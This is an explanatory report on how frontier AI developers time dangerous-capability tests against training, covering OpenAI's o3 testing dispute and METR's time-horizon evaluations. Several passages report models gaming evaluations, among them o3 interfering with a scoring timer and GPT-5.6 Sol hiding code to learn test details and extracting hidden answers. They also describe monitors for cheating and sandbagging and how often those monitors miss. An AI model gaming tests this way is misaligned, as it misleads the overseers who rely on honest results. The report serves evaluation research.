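# Why frontier developers run dangerous capability tests before training is finished

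## How a model is built, tested and released, and why the tests overlap with training

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, test whether a model could cause severe harm or help someone cause it. These dangerous capability tests usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out by itself. Developers run many of the tests, especially the longer ones, on versions that are still in training rather than waiting for the finished model. They do this partly because of scheduling and partly for reasons that would apply even without time pressure.

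### From pretraining to release

A model's weights store what it has learned. They are a very large collection of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and training adjusts them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text and other data. Software compares the model's guess at the next fragment of a passage with the real one, then adjusts the weights so that the guess would have been slightly better. After training on an enormous amount of text, the model has learned a good deal about biology and computer code, among other subjects, but it does not yet reliably follow instructions.

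Post-training comes next. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. This stage shapes skills as well as behaviour, and it may continue until shortly before release. A model's ability to find flaws in software, for example, can therefore still rise in the last weeks before a scheduled launch.

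During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Testing an unfinished model means testing a checkpoint, because testers need a version that doesn't change while training continues. They often also need a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the document published with the models to describe their tests and results, mentions a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. Safeguards are the measures that limit harm from a model: refusal training, filters against misuse, and protection of the weights against theft. Refusal training in particular can hide an ability. A model that declines a question about a pathogen may still contain the answer, and a determined user may be able to extract it. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account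 of current practice from an industry body of AI developers, counts it as good practice to keep less restricted versions just for testing, sometimes with extra training in the ability of concern.

The freeze is when the weights to be released stop changing, and the final weights are the exact version released. Developers can still change what surrounds the weights, such as safeguards. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone with additional safeguards and Mythos 5.1, with some of those safeguards relaxed, to people and organisations it has vetted.

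Developers often let their own staff and systems use a model before they release it to the public, a step known as internal deployment. This step can begin before the freeze, because staff can work with a checkpoint, and it sometimes begins before testing is complete. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked companies whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. In its *Survey Responses* (2025), one company said it had completed all the outside tests of cyberattack skills, scheming and situational awareness beforehand, but not all of its other outside tests, while another said it had completed the outside tests only afterwards. Release is the last step, and it can mean a chat product, paid access for programmers, or publication of the weights for anyone to download. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups the company's protections in much the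 same sequence: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

### Three kinds of test

A test suite is a fixed set of tasks that developers run and score together, largely with software. It may contain questions on practical biology research, programming problems, or "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum says that comparing a new model with earlier ones on mostly automated tests takes days. Some suites take far longer. Quick tests provide only limited evidence. A capture-the-flag exercise covers a small part of a real attack, and a high score on biology questions is weak evidence that a person with the model's help could obtain the materials or work in a laboratory.

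In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model by hand for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. A virologist can ask a follow-up question, notice that a confident answer is subtly wrong, and try another approach. Developers often combine this work with automated tests to find out whether a model removes a particular obstacle to severe harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that such an assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a level of concern. This period begins when the testers receive the version they will test, and it lasts longer if they find something that needs a closer look or more experts.

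Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. In a typical design, biology novices attempt technical tasks related to engineering pathogens, with safe substitutes for the dangerous parts. Some of them have the AI model, and the rest have only ordinary online resources. The difference in performance between the groups is the uplift. This tests whether a model helps people do harm more directly than a quiz does. However, the organisers provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to arrange, so the study may overstate the danger. If there are few participants, a real effect may also be hard to distinguish from chance. The Frontier Model Forum describes these studies as extremely resource-intensive and suggests that developers might do better to run them periodically, to gauge the general level of risk, than to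 run one for every release.

A single model can go through all three. For biology and chemistry alone, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists an uplift trial on acquiring biological weapons, expert red-teaming and several task sets for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. The task sets cover virology, computational biology and ways around the screening of DNA orders.

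### What a developer decides from the results

The scores matter because developers have tied decisions to them in advance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares the safety policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's policy has two. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not then deploy the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The more severe level, "Critical", requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the first Critical finding, for cybersecurity,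 which the company reached after an early assessment and further tests.

So the decision is rarely just whether to launch. A developer may release the model with stronger filters, restrict it to trusted users, tighten the security around the weights, or stop. Nine of the twelve policies contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies may want to separate the people who run the tests from the people who make the final decision, so that testers can work without direct pressure from the project. That is sensible, but the testers then have to write up their results, and the decision-makers need enough time before launch to read them, question them and act.

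### The schedule arithmetic

Suppose a test lasts *d* days and its results must be ready *r* days before launch. Then it has to start *d* + *r* days before launch. If the freeze comes *F* days before launch, the test starts

*d* + *r* − *F*

days before the weights are final. When this number is positive, at least the first part of the test has to run on a checkpoint. When it is zero or negative, the whole test fits after the freeze.

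In a hypothetical example, the freeze comes 10 days before launch (*F* = 10), and decision-makers need the results 3 days before launch (*r* = 3).

| Test | Length (*d*) | Latest start, before launch | Latest start, relative to the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | 4 days | 7 days | 3 days after |
| Expert red-teaming | 21 days | 24 days | 14 days before |
| Uplift study | 70 days | 73 days | 63 days before |

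The 4-day suite fits comfortably, but the other two are far too long, and this result is not very sensitive to the numbers. A 14-day red-team exercise, about the upper end of the Frontier Model Forum's usual range, would still have to start a week before the freeze. Even if the decision-makers got their results on launch day, the 21-day exercise would have to start 11 days before the freeze.

One of three ways to close the gap is to shorten the test. With these figures, the longest test that fits after the freeze is *F* − *r*, or 7 days, so the red-team exercise would lose two-thirds of its length and the uplift study nine-tenths. More computers may speed up a test suite, but they help much less with a study whose participants must learn and carry out a laboratory procedure.

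Another option is to freeze the model earlier, which in the formula means raising *F* to at least *d* + *r*. The red-team exercise then needs a freeze 24 days before launch, and the uplift study needs one 73 days before. A developer can do this by ending post-training sooner, which gives up whatever those weeks would have added to the model, or by keeping the training plan and delaying the launch. Either way, a finished model goes unreleased for more than ten weeks while the uplift study runs.

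The remaining option is to accept evidence from an older checkpoint. This adds no delay, but it sacrifices some confidence that the results apply to the model people will actually use, because the test doesn't directly measure the effects of the 14 or 63 days of training that follow that checkpoint. To limit this loss, some developers are exploring ways to test a nearby checkpoint thoroughly and then use automated measurements to verify that later changes stay within acceptable bounds. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum judged these techniques "not yet reliable" and reported that developers therefore estimate conservatively how much a model's abilities might still change.

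A conservative developer leaves a safety buffer between the score at which it acts and the score at which it believes the danger begins. Say the danger begins at 60 per cent on some test and the developer acts at 40. Any checkpoint that scores below 40 can gain up to 20 points in its remaining training without reaching 60. The online guide *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* accepts leaving the final model untested if the buffer is large enough. It adds that if post-training improves performance substantially, either the buffer must be very large or the developer must give the test version high-quality post-training of its own. This proviso matters a lot for current models. But the size of the buffer depends on a forecast of what the remaining training will do, and such forecasts are weak.

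Developers describe testing their models at different stages. Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 come from the final checkpoints "unless otherwise specified", though its outside testers may see other versions. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the company ran every test on a "near-final release checkpoint". Microsoft's policy, as METR quotes it, includes a quick screening test during pretraining, after pretraining and again before deployment, with deeper tests for any model that shows frontier abilities. Meta's policy provides for an initial round on a first checkpoint and for repeats as a model "nears or completes training", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). That assessment gave Meta no marks for the frequency of its tests, because the policy ties them neither to fixed periods nor to the computing power used in training.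 The criticism is fair, because "nears" could mean two days or two months, which would give very different results in the arithmetic above.

### Reasons that would survive unlimited time

A fixed launch date and the cost of waiting are reasons of convenience. They may matter a lot to a company with competitors, but they would no longer apply if the developer were willing to freeze the weights and test for as long as necessary before launch. Two other reasons for testing during training would remain.

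Safeguards must be ready at release. A developer that learns of a dangerous ability early can plan its safeguards while training continues, rather than starting after the freeze. With unlimited time it could hold the launch until the filters were built, so for filters this reason overlaps with the previous ones. Refusal training is different because it changes the weights, so some testing has to happen before training ends if the results are to influence it. If tests after the freeze show that the model needs more refusal training, the developer has to undo the freeze, train again and then check whether the old results still hold for the new weights. The same is true if it decides to remove certain material from the training data.

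The other reason is that a model can do harm during training or internal deployment. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) names theft of the weights, misuse by the developer's own employees, and AI agents that pursue unintended goals while the company trains or uses them. Delaying launch reduces none of these risks, and it prolongs the risk of theft because the weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. METR asks developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* sets a separate deadline for each threat: during training for theft, before internal deployment for a model scheming against its developer or escaping, and before external deployment for misuse by the public. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) goes further and favours requiring structured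 safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

The usefulness of testing a checkpoint depends on which risk the developer is worried about. If the worry is that someone will steal the model next week, or that it will misbehave on the company's own servers, the current checkpoint is the right thing to test because it is the model that poses the risk. For predicting what the public will do with the released model, the checkpoint is only a stand-in for final weights that do not exist yet.

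## OpenAI's o3 and the pressure of launch dates

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), these people complained that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to assess the company's models, and that the tests had become less thorough. Five days after the article appeared, OpenAI released the next model in line, o3, a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of thought before it answers.

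### The complaints and OpenAI's reply

The article compared o3's testing with that of GPT-4, which OpenAI had launched in March 2023. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, GPT-4's testers had up to six months, and some dangerous abilities became apparent only after two months. Some of o3's testers expected to have less than a week. One person who knew the work on o3 attributed the change to demand for the technology, saying "they want it out faster", and called this reckless. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* names Meta, Google and xAI as the competitors the sources had in mind.

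Two other complaints concerned which models OpenAI tested. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints and then release a model that had since changed. The other complaint was about fine-tuning tests, in which a developer trains a model further on specialised material, such as virology, to see how much a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but the Financial Times reported that it had run them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder adds that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model from earlier that year, mentions a fine-tuned GPT-4o solving a biological task but gives no such result for any newer model.

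OpenAI disputed the criticism. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI argued that automated tests had made the work more efficient, allowing a shorter testing period, and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It replied that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. It also said it had tested its models and put safeguards in place against catastrophic risks. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the article the following week, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains the High and Critical levels.

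"Nearly identical" is hard to judge without a measure of the difference. Five months earlier, OpenAI's own researchers had been more cautious. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) wrote that early access can help a developer decide how to train a model further, but that the results may be obsolete once the model's abilities improve or the developer adds safeguards. They also warned that versions without post-training generally don't show everything the model could do. A checkpoint from the last days of training has much less of this problem, so OpenAI's reply may be right for some of its tests and wrong for others.

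OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that the company ran automated tests throughout training and a final set on the launch candidates, the versions it intended to release. It gave outside testers both early checkpoints and launch candidates. METR's work, on earlier checkpoints, spanned 15 days, so not every tester had "less than a week". OpenAI also describes some extra training for test purposes, for example to make a helpful-only version. That answers part of the fine-tuning complaint, but removing a model's refusals to biology questions is different from training it to be better at biology.

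### How a fixed date uses up testing time

A company usually chooses a launch date for reasons that have little to do with testing. A rival may be about to release something, or a large customer may expect the new model by a certain month. The final tests come after training, so if training overruns and nobody wants to move the launch, there is less time for testing.

Say the developer plans to give testers a version *T* days before launch and needs their results *r* days before launch. Training then runs *s* days late. The time left for testing is

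*T* − *s* − *r* days.

Testing time can shrink a great deal without anyone deciding to cut it. With *T* = 31 and *r* = 3, the plan allows 28 days for testing. If training runs two weeks late, 14 days remain. In a six-month training programme, that is a delay of about 8 per cent, yet the testers lose half their time. A delay of 25 days would leave them three days. If the company launches a week early in response to a competitor's announcement, the testers lose that week too.

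Starting tests on an earlier checkpoint would give testers more time, but the former employee objected to that practice, so the complaints in the Financial Times are in tension.

OpenAI had already had trouble with a fixed launch date in 2024. Windows Central cites an earlier report that the company sent invitations to a GPT-4o launch party before its safety team had run its tests. "We basically failed at the process," a source said. A company can still postpone a launch after sending invitations, but the people running the tests know that a delay is then more awkward.

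### How long outside testers have had

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the published figures with the help of an AI model and spot-checked some of them. In the table below, the rows for GPT-4 and o3 come from OpenAI's system cards. The other rows come from system cards and testers' reports as miclchen quotes or summarises them. The testers include METR, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

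| Model and launch | Tester | Disclosed time | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | About 7 months | Start of recruitment to launch |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Access |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months | First access to launch, inferred from dates |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Access to end of testing |
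| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | Span of work on earlier checkpoints |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Span of work |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Span of work |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Span of testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Testing time |
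| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Span of work on two checkpoints |

The compilation stops at GPT-5.5, so it cannot show whether testers had more time with the models of late 2026.

### Whether testing time has really shrunk

The first row of the table measures something different from the other rows, and it accounts for most of the apparent drop from seven months to about a week.

The system card that accompanies OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, but not how long any of them had the model. The well-known six months covers "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration", which includes OpenAI's own staff retraining the model and improving its safeguards, as well as testing it. Setting those six months against METR's 15 days on o3 compares a company's whole safety programme with one outside group's project.

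Despite GPT-4's longer testing period, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, never had the final version. It tested whether several early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, but it could not fine-tune them. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version had relevant improvements, including better problem-solving, and that a reliable judgement would need further experiments on it. OpenAI dates its own adversarial testing of the launch version to 10 March 2023, four days before release, although it had tested similar versions earlier. Outside testers of o3 had better access than those of GPT-4, because they received launch candidates.

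It is fairer to compare testing times for one tester and one developer. METR's times for OpenAI's models were 6 days for o1-preview, 7 for GPT-4.5, 15 for o3, 21 for GPT-5 and 14 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the Financial Times published its report while these times were rising. I wouldn't put much weight on five numbers, particularly as some measure days of access and others measure days of work. The two parties also disagree about o3. METR's report, as miclchen quotes it, gives three weeks, while OpenAI gives 15 days. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from 8 days for Claude Opus 4.5 to 3 working days for Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months later.

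The length of access can also overstate working time, since seven days may include a weekend, test setup and technical faults. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before release, but its evaluation spanned three weeks. miclchen lists only models with a published duration, which leaves out many whose outside tests were of undisclosed length. These omissions could skew the list toward longer or shorter periods, because developers have a reason to publish generous testing periods and testers who felt rushed have a reason to mention short ones as a caveat.

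Testing time per model has fallen partly because developers release models more often. Between late August 2024 and August 2025, METR spent roughly eight weeks in total testing the o1 models, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5. That would seem thorough for a single model. Spreading the time over four releases is reasonable if the lessons from one model apply to the next, but it is less useful when a new model does something its predecessors did not.

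During GPT-4's development, OpenAI built automated tests to compare checkpoints faster, and Ahmad and colleagues describe turning what human red-teamers discover into tests that software can repeat. A danger that took two months to find in 2022 might therefore take hours to check for in 2025. This is the best argument for OpenAI's position, and it works well for dangers that somebody has already found.

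Automated scores can miss unexpected behaviour. In one programming task, METR found that o3 had tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for instance by interfering with the timer so that its code appeared implausibly fast. Judged by automated score alone, these attempts would have looked excellent. METR found the problem within its short testing period, which counts in favour of short tests, but it had to look beyond the scores to do so.

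The published figures suggest that testing time fell from months to days or weeks between early 2024 and early 2025, but they don't show a steady decline after that. They also suggest a different criticism, that testing time has not grown with the models' abilities. OpenAI wrote in o3's system card that several biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A small error in the assessment matters more when a model is closer to such a threshold.

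### The argument about competition

OpenAI attributed the shorter tests to automation, while the newspaper's sources attributed them to competition. Both may be right. But if automation were the whole explanation, the tests that software can speed up would get shorter and the slower, specialised ones would continue. OpenAI reportedly had not fine-tuned its newer models for dangerous tasks, which suggests that it was also dropping some of the slower work, though it may have judged that work unnecessary for those models.

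OpenAI had worried about this pressure itself. In GPT-4's system card, it cited the risk of "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards" as one reason for spending six months on safety before launch. It also asked expert forecasters how its launch plans might affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race down, but OpenAI launched in March 2023. If the forecasters were right, a leading company's own launch dates add to the pressure it feels to launch quickly.

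The usual model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers can each test for one week or for four. If one takes four weeks while the other takes one, the slower company loses customers. If both take four, neither loses customers to the other. Whatever its rival does, each company gains by taking one week, so both do, even though both would prefer that both took four. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies this reasoning to a petition whose signatories included people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories stated that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

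How well the model fits depends on how much a developer loses by waiting. A three-week delay may matter little if customers are slow to switch, and a company that releases a dangerous AI model may suffer for it. In either case, a developer could test longer without waiting for its rivals to agree. But much of the harm from a biological or cyber attack would fall on people who are neither the company's customers nor its shareholders, so even a company that judged its own interests perfectly would tend to test too little.

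### Launch pressure in late 2026

In April 2025, insiders mostly complained that a launch was coming too soon. By November 2026, the dispute inside the laboratories was no longer only about how much time testers get. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of the internal debates, reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models, and that some people wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

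The companies' replies had changed too. OpenAI defended the speed of its tests in 2025, but in 2026 a spokesperson told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic did so six days later. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported a training delay of at least six weeks and a rise of roughly 7 per cent in the company's shares. The rise is weak evidence against the idea that any company that slows down alone must suffer for it, because it covers only one morning's trading and reflects the reaction of investors, not customers.

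The pressure remained. Researchers told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, much as the newspaper's sources had said about o3. Withholding a model from the public relieves only the pressure to launch it. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a company has strong reasons to use such models internally as soon as it can. Unreleased models also caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents.

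## METR's tests of GPT-5 and its successors: why a test suite takes weeks

Competition and fixed launch dates leave testers little time, and a test suite can take weeks, even though software does most of the work and it should be the easiest kind of test to fit between the freeze and the launch. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to put a model through its main suite, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, although the runs themselves should take only about a day. The rest of the time goes on setting up, repairing and checking, and people do much of that work.

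### Two evaluations in 2025

METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that OpenAI gave outside testers much more access than usual. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a new checklist of questions made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

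METR had less time with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model that OpenAI released on 19 November 2025. METR published this timeline with its results:

| November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4th | METR receives an early checkpoint |
| 5th | METR gains access to that checkpoint's written reasoning and sends OpenAI its checklist |
| 7th | METR receives a second checkpoint |
| 10th | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
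| 11th | METR learns that the second checkpoint is the final one |
| 12th | METR learns that a bug may have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally repeat its tests |
| 14th | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |
| 19th | METR publishes its report |

METR therefore had the final weights for 12 days before launch, but for the first four it didn't know they were final. It sent its preliminary report five days before launch, which left seven days for testing, and the warning about the bug came five days into that period. METR collected its main results after the warning, which would have been much harder if it had not already spent a week working with the model.

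### What the time horizon measures

METR's main result for each model is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, a measure METR introduced in March 2025. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. It is not how long the model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

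To find the human times, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In one form, the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

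For Codex-Max, METR used 170 tasks and estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The model's 80 per cent horizon was only about half an hour. These two estimates give a *b* of about 0.8, which means the curve predicts that Codex-Max would succeed at roughly 30 per cent of tasks that take a person eight hours. Its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at 2 hours 42 minutes.

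Despite its wide interval, the estimate can still be usefully compared with GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and METR gave both models largely the same ones. If those tasks happen to be too easy, both estimates will be too high, so the comparison between the models is more reliable than either estimate alone.

### Where the days go

METR starts with the agent software, often called a scaffold, which gives the model tools and returns the result of each action to it. For an unreleased model, METR must first set up access controls and debug whatever is new in the developer's interface. It then tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses among several kinds of scaffold, and fixes failures the scaffold caused.

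Codex-Max ran through an interface that lacked a setting METR's software relies on, so each action used more tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. METR raised the limit to 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any of its earlier evaluations. Performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens, so the limit probably did not restrict the model's performance.

METR then starts the main runs. It now runs each task six times as standard, which makes about 1,000 runs. With enough computing power, these can run at the same time and could in theory finish in one day. In practice, the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to need repair, and METR has to start some runs again.

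METR then has to check the successful runs for cheating of the kind it had found in o3. For Codex-Max, METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to screen 385 runs from the two harder groups of tasks. The monitor flagged 27, and METR's reviewers decided that 14 of these were cheating. Those 14 were less than 4 per cent of the runs, but counting them as failures cut the estimated horizon by about an hour. Codex-Max's horizon was only 25 minutes longer than GPT-5's, so misjudging a few runs could have distorted the result by more than the progress METR was trying to measure.

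Failures need checking too, because some tasks have ambiguous instructions or may require a tool that the agent doesn't have. METR read many failed runs by hand and identified seven problematic tasks. Excluding them raised Codex-Max's horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warned that this correction is biased, because it had looked for faults only where the model failed. Excluding the tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by about the same proportion.

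METR reviewed these failures on an earlier checkpoint of Codex-Max. Using an earlier checkpoint hardly affects the search for broken tasks, since an impossible task is still impossible for the final model. It matters more for METR's judgement that the other failures reflected real limits of the model, because a few more days of training might remove some of those limits.

A model may also do better with different agent software, so METR tried two alternatives to its usual software. The model's estimated horizon fell below one hour with OpenAI's Codex software. A simple version that automatically condenses the agent's working history also seemed to do worse than METR's usual software. METR couldn't run these comparisons on exactly the same tasks, so they show only that it had probably not missed a large and easy improvement.

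The last worry is that the model deliberately underperformed. METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's written reasoning, partly with the GPT-5 monitor and partly by hand, and found no sign of this. The monitor had earlier caught 79 per cent of artificial examples, so it could miss real ones. METR therefore also relied on OpenAI's assurances, including that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results. METR did not independently verify these assurances. OpenAI took five days to answer the most critical questions, about half the time between METR's first access and its preliminary report.

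More computing power can shorten the main runs, the automated screening and the trials with other agent software. It does little to speed up debugging a new interface, repairing tasks, deciding whether a strange solution is cheating, or getting answers from a developer's staff. If the main runs take one day of a ten-day evaluation, speeding them up can save at most one day. More reviewers would help because they could divide up the transcripts. Better AI monitors would also help, but nearly half of the runs that METR's monitor flagged for cheating were false alarms, so people still had to decide each case.

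### A forecast for the next six months

A developer can easily replace a checkpoint before a two-week test of it is finished. METR therefore asked a broader question than whether one particular set of weights was dangerous.

METR was concerned that AI might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, and that a model might acquire and keep the resources to run itself independently of people. Because either could happen before a release, METR wanted to know whether any model OpenAI was likely to build soon would be capable of them.

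METR extended its conclusion about GPT-5 to cover "further incremental development", which it defined as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR later acknowledged that this was circular, since it amounts to finding that future models will be safe as long as they are not much more capable. For Codex-Max, its conclusion covered a fixed period of six months instead.

To make the forecast, METR resampled its data many times. Each sample gave a slightly different estimate of Codex-Max's horizon and of how quickly OpenAI's models had been improving. METR projected every sample forward, starting 60 days in the past in case OpenAI had already been using a similarly capable model internally. It then took the value that only 2.5 per cent of the projections exceeded on each future date, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026.

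METR expected most reasonable variations on this method to give a horizon of less than 20 hours, and judged that even 20 hours would be too short for either danger. A model with that horizon would still fail about half of 20-hour programming tasks. METR also argued that reviewing and correcting AI-written code often takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, so a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do nearly all the engineering with very little supervision. Agents had also generally done worse in messy real situations than on tests. Some could complete hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

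This is a version of the safety buffer that uses an explicit forecast instead of a guess about the remaining training. If the pessimistic forecast for April is acceptable, it matters little whether METR tested the checkpoint from 4 November or the one from 7 November. But the argument holds only if the trend stays steady. METR excluded exceptional breakthroughs and unusually large increases in computing power, and it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months. It also did not assess misuse or biological and chemical weapons, where a small improvement could remove the one obstacle that had stopped an attacker.

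### How the forecast held up

The measurements of OpenAI's public models stayed well below the bound. Aigazine, a news site, reported a horizon of about 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, which METR added to its results in February 2026. For GPT-5.4, which METR added on 10 April, Smith reported about 5.7 hours, with cheating counted as failure, in an AI-generated article for gentic.news. Both figures are less than half of 13 hours 25 minutes, but they are second-hand, and METR's 3 March correction of a calculation mistake may have changed the first.

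They are also close to what a simple extrapolation would have predicted. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months over the long term and every four months more recently. Starting from 2 hours 42 minutes, five months of growth at the faster rate gives about 6.4 hours.

However, METR made its forecast with one suite and took the later measurements with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, which it introduced in early 2026. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original measure had taken human contractors eight hours or less. The forecast was also supposed to cover unreleased models, so measurements of public models can only partly check it.

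The old suite would probably not have shown that the forecast was too low. METR calculated the time horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best result of any real agent on each task. Even with the real agents' lucky successes included, its horizon was only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the problematic tasks. A model at METR's upper bound would have been near or beyond the limit of what the suite could measure.

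METR soon reached the limit of the new suite as well. In March 2026 it ran limited tests on an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added the result to its public page on 8 May, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks would raise the limit, but someone has to time people doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. An evaluator that started this work only after receiving a checkpoint would need a long time to finish it.

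Two later analyses help show how reliable the forecast is. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR treated the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An upward shift of that size would turn 13 hours 25 minutes into about 31 hours, well above the 20 hours that METR had considered safe.

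The other analysis suggests that METR's forecast is too high rather than too low. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth that METR extrapolated was probably of the easier kind.

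### GPT-5.6 Sol and the value of final weights

For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR published on 26 June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, so METR did not have to worry about the model changing. OpenAI also provided a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's own agent software, and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR still could not produce a time horizon estimate it trusted.

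The trouble was cheating. METR detected a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate then depended on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
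|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

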